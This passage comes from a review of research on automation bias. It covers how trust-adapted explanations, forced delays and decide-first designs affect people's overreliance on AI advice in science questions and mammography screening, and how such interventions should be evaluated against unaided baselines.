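| Science questions with Llama 3.1 | Ordinary assistance | Assistance adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Refused a correct answer, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final decisions correct, when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

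Each question had two options, and the researchers counted only cases in which the person and the model disagreed, so everyone who switched to a wrong answer had started with the correct one. Even with the counter-explanations, trusting participants gave up a correct answer in more than four out of ten cases.

Adapting explanations to trust may not have caused the improvement. Explanations on every problem helped less than occasional ones, and sometimes did harm. Srinivasan and Thomason take this as support for showing them according to trust, but people may also stop reading explanations that appear every time. A comparison with equally rare explanations shown at random moments would separate the two possibilities. Delay may also have contributed, because participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

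Another problem with comparing only the decisions people made when their trust was high or low is that the assistance itself may have changed their trust, and with it which people and problems fell into each category. When the researchers averaged the results by person, most conditions also had fewer than ten people with enough decisions to measure overreliance or underreliance.

Even if the method works, it requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating this from the record of the interaction, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with participants' trust ratings, and none of the five identified moments of high or low trust well, so a working system would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. Participants also learned the correct answer after each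 problem, which gave them a sound basis for adjusting their trust that most doctors would not have.

### Making people decide first or wait

Other interventions change how people reach a decision without trying to change their opinion of the aid. Designers call them cognitive forcing when they make people stop and think before accepting the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

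Srinivasan and Thomason later tested a forced delay on science questions. When trust was above 8, participants saw the AI's advice and then had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. The delay reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. It gave participants no new information about the AI, so it probably helped by giving them time to think, although the researchers do not report whether it affected trust. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before its advice, did not help people accept more of its correct answers, so a delay seems to help only when people have something to consider.

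Making people decide before they see the AI's advice has worked less well. Every participant in *Adjust for Trust* answered before seeing the AI's answer, including those who then switched to Llama's wrong answers 56% of the time. The radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues adopted wrong AI recommendations about as often after forming a first impression as when they saw the recommendation first. The two rates do not measure exactly the same thing, but they give little reason to think that deciding first protects people once they see contradictory advice.

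Requiring users to decide before they see the tool's output should be more useful against omission errors. A mammogram reader who has to record a decision before any prompts appear cannot skip part of the film because the software left it unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues discuss this remedy as an example of how a designer can treat one cause of error and miss the others. Recording a decision takes time, and time pressure is one reason readers search less, so the remedy could lead to more omission errors.

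It also does not help a reader who has raised her threshold for recall because she expects the prompts to give her a second chance. She may search the whole film, follow the procedure and still record "no recall" for a woman she would have recalled if working alone. If the woman has cancer and the software marks nothing, the reader misses it, and her decision appears independent in the log. Alberdi and colleagues offer this as reasoning about their diagram, not as a finding, but signs that the aided readers in their 2004 experiment were more reluctant to recall make it a serious possibility.

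People can easily underestimate how much time such procedures take. A ten-second pause would add 40% to the 25 seconds that readers in the study by Taib and colleagues typically spent on a mammogram with no prompts. A screening service that could not lengthen its sessions would have to save the time elsewhere, perhaps by having readers look at each film more quickly.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

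When people skip checks to save effort, making checking easier could help, since the students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. A designer could put the relevant readings beside the diagnosis instead of on separate screens.

However, Vicente and Matute's participants had the evidence below the AI's label and still followed many wrong labels. Making evidence easy to check removes one reason not to look at it, but doesn't ensure that people look or give it enough weight.

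Asking people about the evidence might address that. A few students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues opened every necessary reading, accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway, and could not correctly report what they had seen. If the system had made them enter the nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis, some might have noticed that the flow was much too low. A question about the evidence is likely to work better than an "Are you sure?" button, which a user can press without looking at anything.

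Reducing false prompts would save readers time, but the software would usually miss more cancers as a result. Readers may also find the absence of prompts more persuasive. In the original mammography trial, the software left about 9% of cancers and 21% of healthy women unmarked, a ratio of roughly 0.4. If a designer reduced false prompts and the software then left 15% of cancers and 50% of healthy women unmarked, the ratio would fall to 0.3. Readers would have better reason to be reassured by an unmarked film, even though the software would miss more cancers than before.

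The table below matches each cause of error to a remedy that acts on it. Most of the pairings are inferred from how the mechanism works, and only a few have any experimental support.

| What leads to the error | A remedy that fits | What it may leave or make worse |
|---|---|---|
| She overrates the aid | Accurate figures on its errors, or failures during training | She may reject more correct advice |
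| She searches less when nothing is marked | A recorded decision before prompts appear | Time pressure, and a raised threshold |
| She treats a prompt as a diagnosis | Figures on how often marked and unmarked features are cancer | Rare cases where the average misleads |
| She demands stronger signs before acting | Comparison of her recall rate with and without the aid | More recalls of healthy women |
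| She loses time to false prompts | Fewer prompts, or more time per case | More targets that the aid misses |
| She feels less responsible | A decision recorded under her own name | Defensive recalls |
| She is unsure and has no better source | Earlier films, or a colleague to ask | Delay |
| She skips checks to save effort | Evidence shown beside the advice | Looking without taking it in |
| She looks without taking it in | A question about what the evidence shows | Routine answers after many cases |
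| She is drawn towards a number | Her own estimate before the aid's appears | Later revision towards the aid's number |

Reducing time lost to false prompts would prevent errors that are not automation bias in the strict sense, but a hospital has just as much reason to prevent them. Several causes may also operate in the same person, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that removing one may bring no benefit if another causes most of the errors. They recommend observing the aid in use where possible and building in settings that its owners can adjust later.

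A remedy can help on average while moving the risk from one group to another. A new procedure might help most doctors but hinder a few, or reduce missed cancers in most women but increase them in a particular age group. There is some reason to take this seriously, since the software in the original trial seemed to help weaker readers and hinder the strongest.

### When a warning lowers accuracy

A warning that makes people less likely to follow wrong advice can also make them less likely to follow correct advice. Whether they end up more accurate depends on how often the aid is right when they disagree with it.

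In an invented example, a doctor chooses between two diagnoses for each patient, and the software's advice differs from her first choice in 200 cases. The advice is right in 140 of them and wrong in 60. A warning reduces the share of wrong advice she follows from 60% to 30%, and the share of correct advice she follows from 80% to 65%.

| Invented example | Without the warning | With the warning |
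|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, of 140 | 112 (80%) | 91 (65%) |
| Wrong advice followed, of 60 | 36 (60%) | 18 (30%) |
| Final diagnoses correct, of 200 | 136 (68%) | 133 (66.5%) |

This warning prevents 18 errors of overreliance, but it also leads her to reject correct advice in 21 more cases, so she makes three more errors overall. An evaluation that counted only overreliance would make the warning look like a great success.

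If p is the share of disagreements in which the aid is right, accuracy falls when:

p × (drop in correct advice followed) > (1 − p) × (drop in wrong advice followed)

Here the left side is 0.7 × 15, or 10.5 percentage points, and the right side is 0.3 × 30, or 9. With the same two drops, the warning lowers her accuracy whenever the software is right in more than two-thirds of disagreements. If the software were right in only half of them, the warning would raise her accuracy from 60% to 67.5%.

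The aid's overall accuracy can't be used as p, the share of disagreements in which the aid is right. Software that is correct for 90% of patients may be right in only half of its disagreements with an expert, because she also gets most of those patients right. For a novice using the same software, p could be much higher. The same warning could therefore make experts more accurate and novices less accurate.

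Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 18 errors the warning prevents are missed cancers, and the 21 it causes are unnecessary further tests, the doctor's patients are probably better off with the warning. A hospital has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other before it can say whether the warning is worth having.

Warnings can do harm when the aid's advice is sound. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and others in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after an explicit warning about bias. In their own experiments, warned participants did no worse than unwarned ones on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, but most of these were so easy that people hardly needed the AI. The result may not hold for faint cancers, because a reader who dismisses a correct prompt may have no other way to find the cancer.

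### What an evaluation must measure

An intervention could change what people think of the aid, and so their trust scores, without preventing any errors. An evaluation therefore has to measure how often people follow wrong advice, how often they miss targets that the aid missed, and how often they use correct advice. It also needs to compare them with people who do the same cases without the aid.

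Vicente and Matute's third experiment shows why the unaided group matters. On the samples that the AI got right but people found hardest, its labels reduced errors from 13% to 5% or less. On the samples it got wrong, errors rose from 4% to about a third. Over all 60 samples, people with the AI made nearly four errors on average, warned or not, while people without it made about two. Comparing only the warned and unwarned groups would show that the warning had failed, but not that people would have been more accurate on this task without the AI.

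An evaluation should compare the decisions of readers who use the aid with those of similar readers who expect no prompts, or with their own from a separate session without the aid. Readers' answers just before they see advice are not a safe baseline, because expecting prompts may make readers less cautious, and those answers would then already include part of the aid's effect. The evaluation should also record how long readers take and how many cases they send for further tests, since a remedy may prevent errors only by using time or capacity that a real service does not have.

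Trust is still worth measuring, before the decision and separately for when the aid gives a prompt and when it gives none, because it helps explain why an intervention worked or failed. If trust falls but errors do not, the trust the questionnaire measured was probably not controlling them. If errors fall but trust does not, the intervention probably worked in some other way, for example by making people look again. If both fall, the cause is unclear, because a warning about an aid also reminds people to check. Researchers could test this by reminding another group to check the evidence, without mentioning the aid's reliability. If that group's errors fell just as much while its trust stayed the same, lowering trust would not have reduced errors any further.
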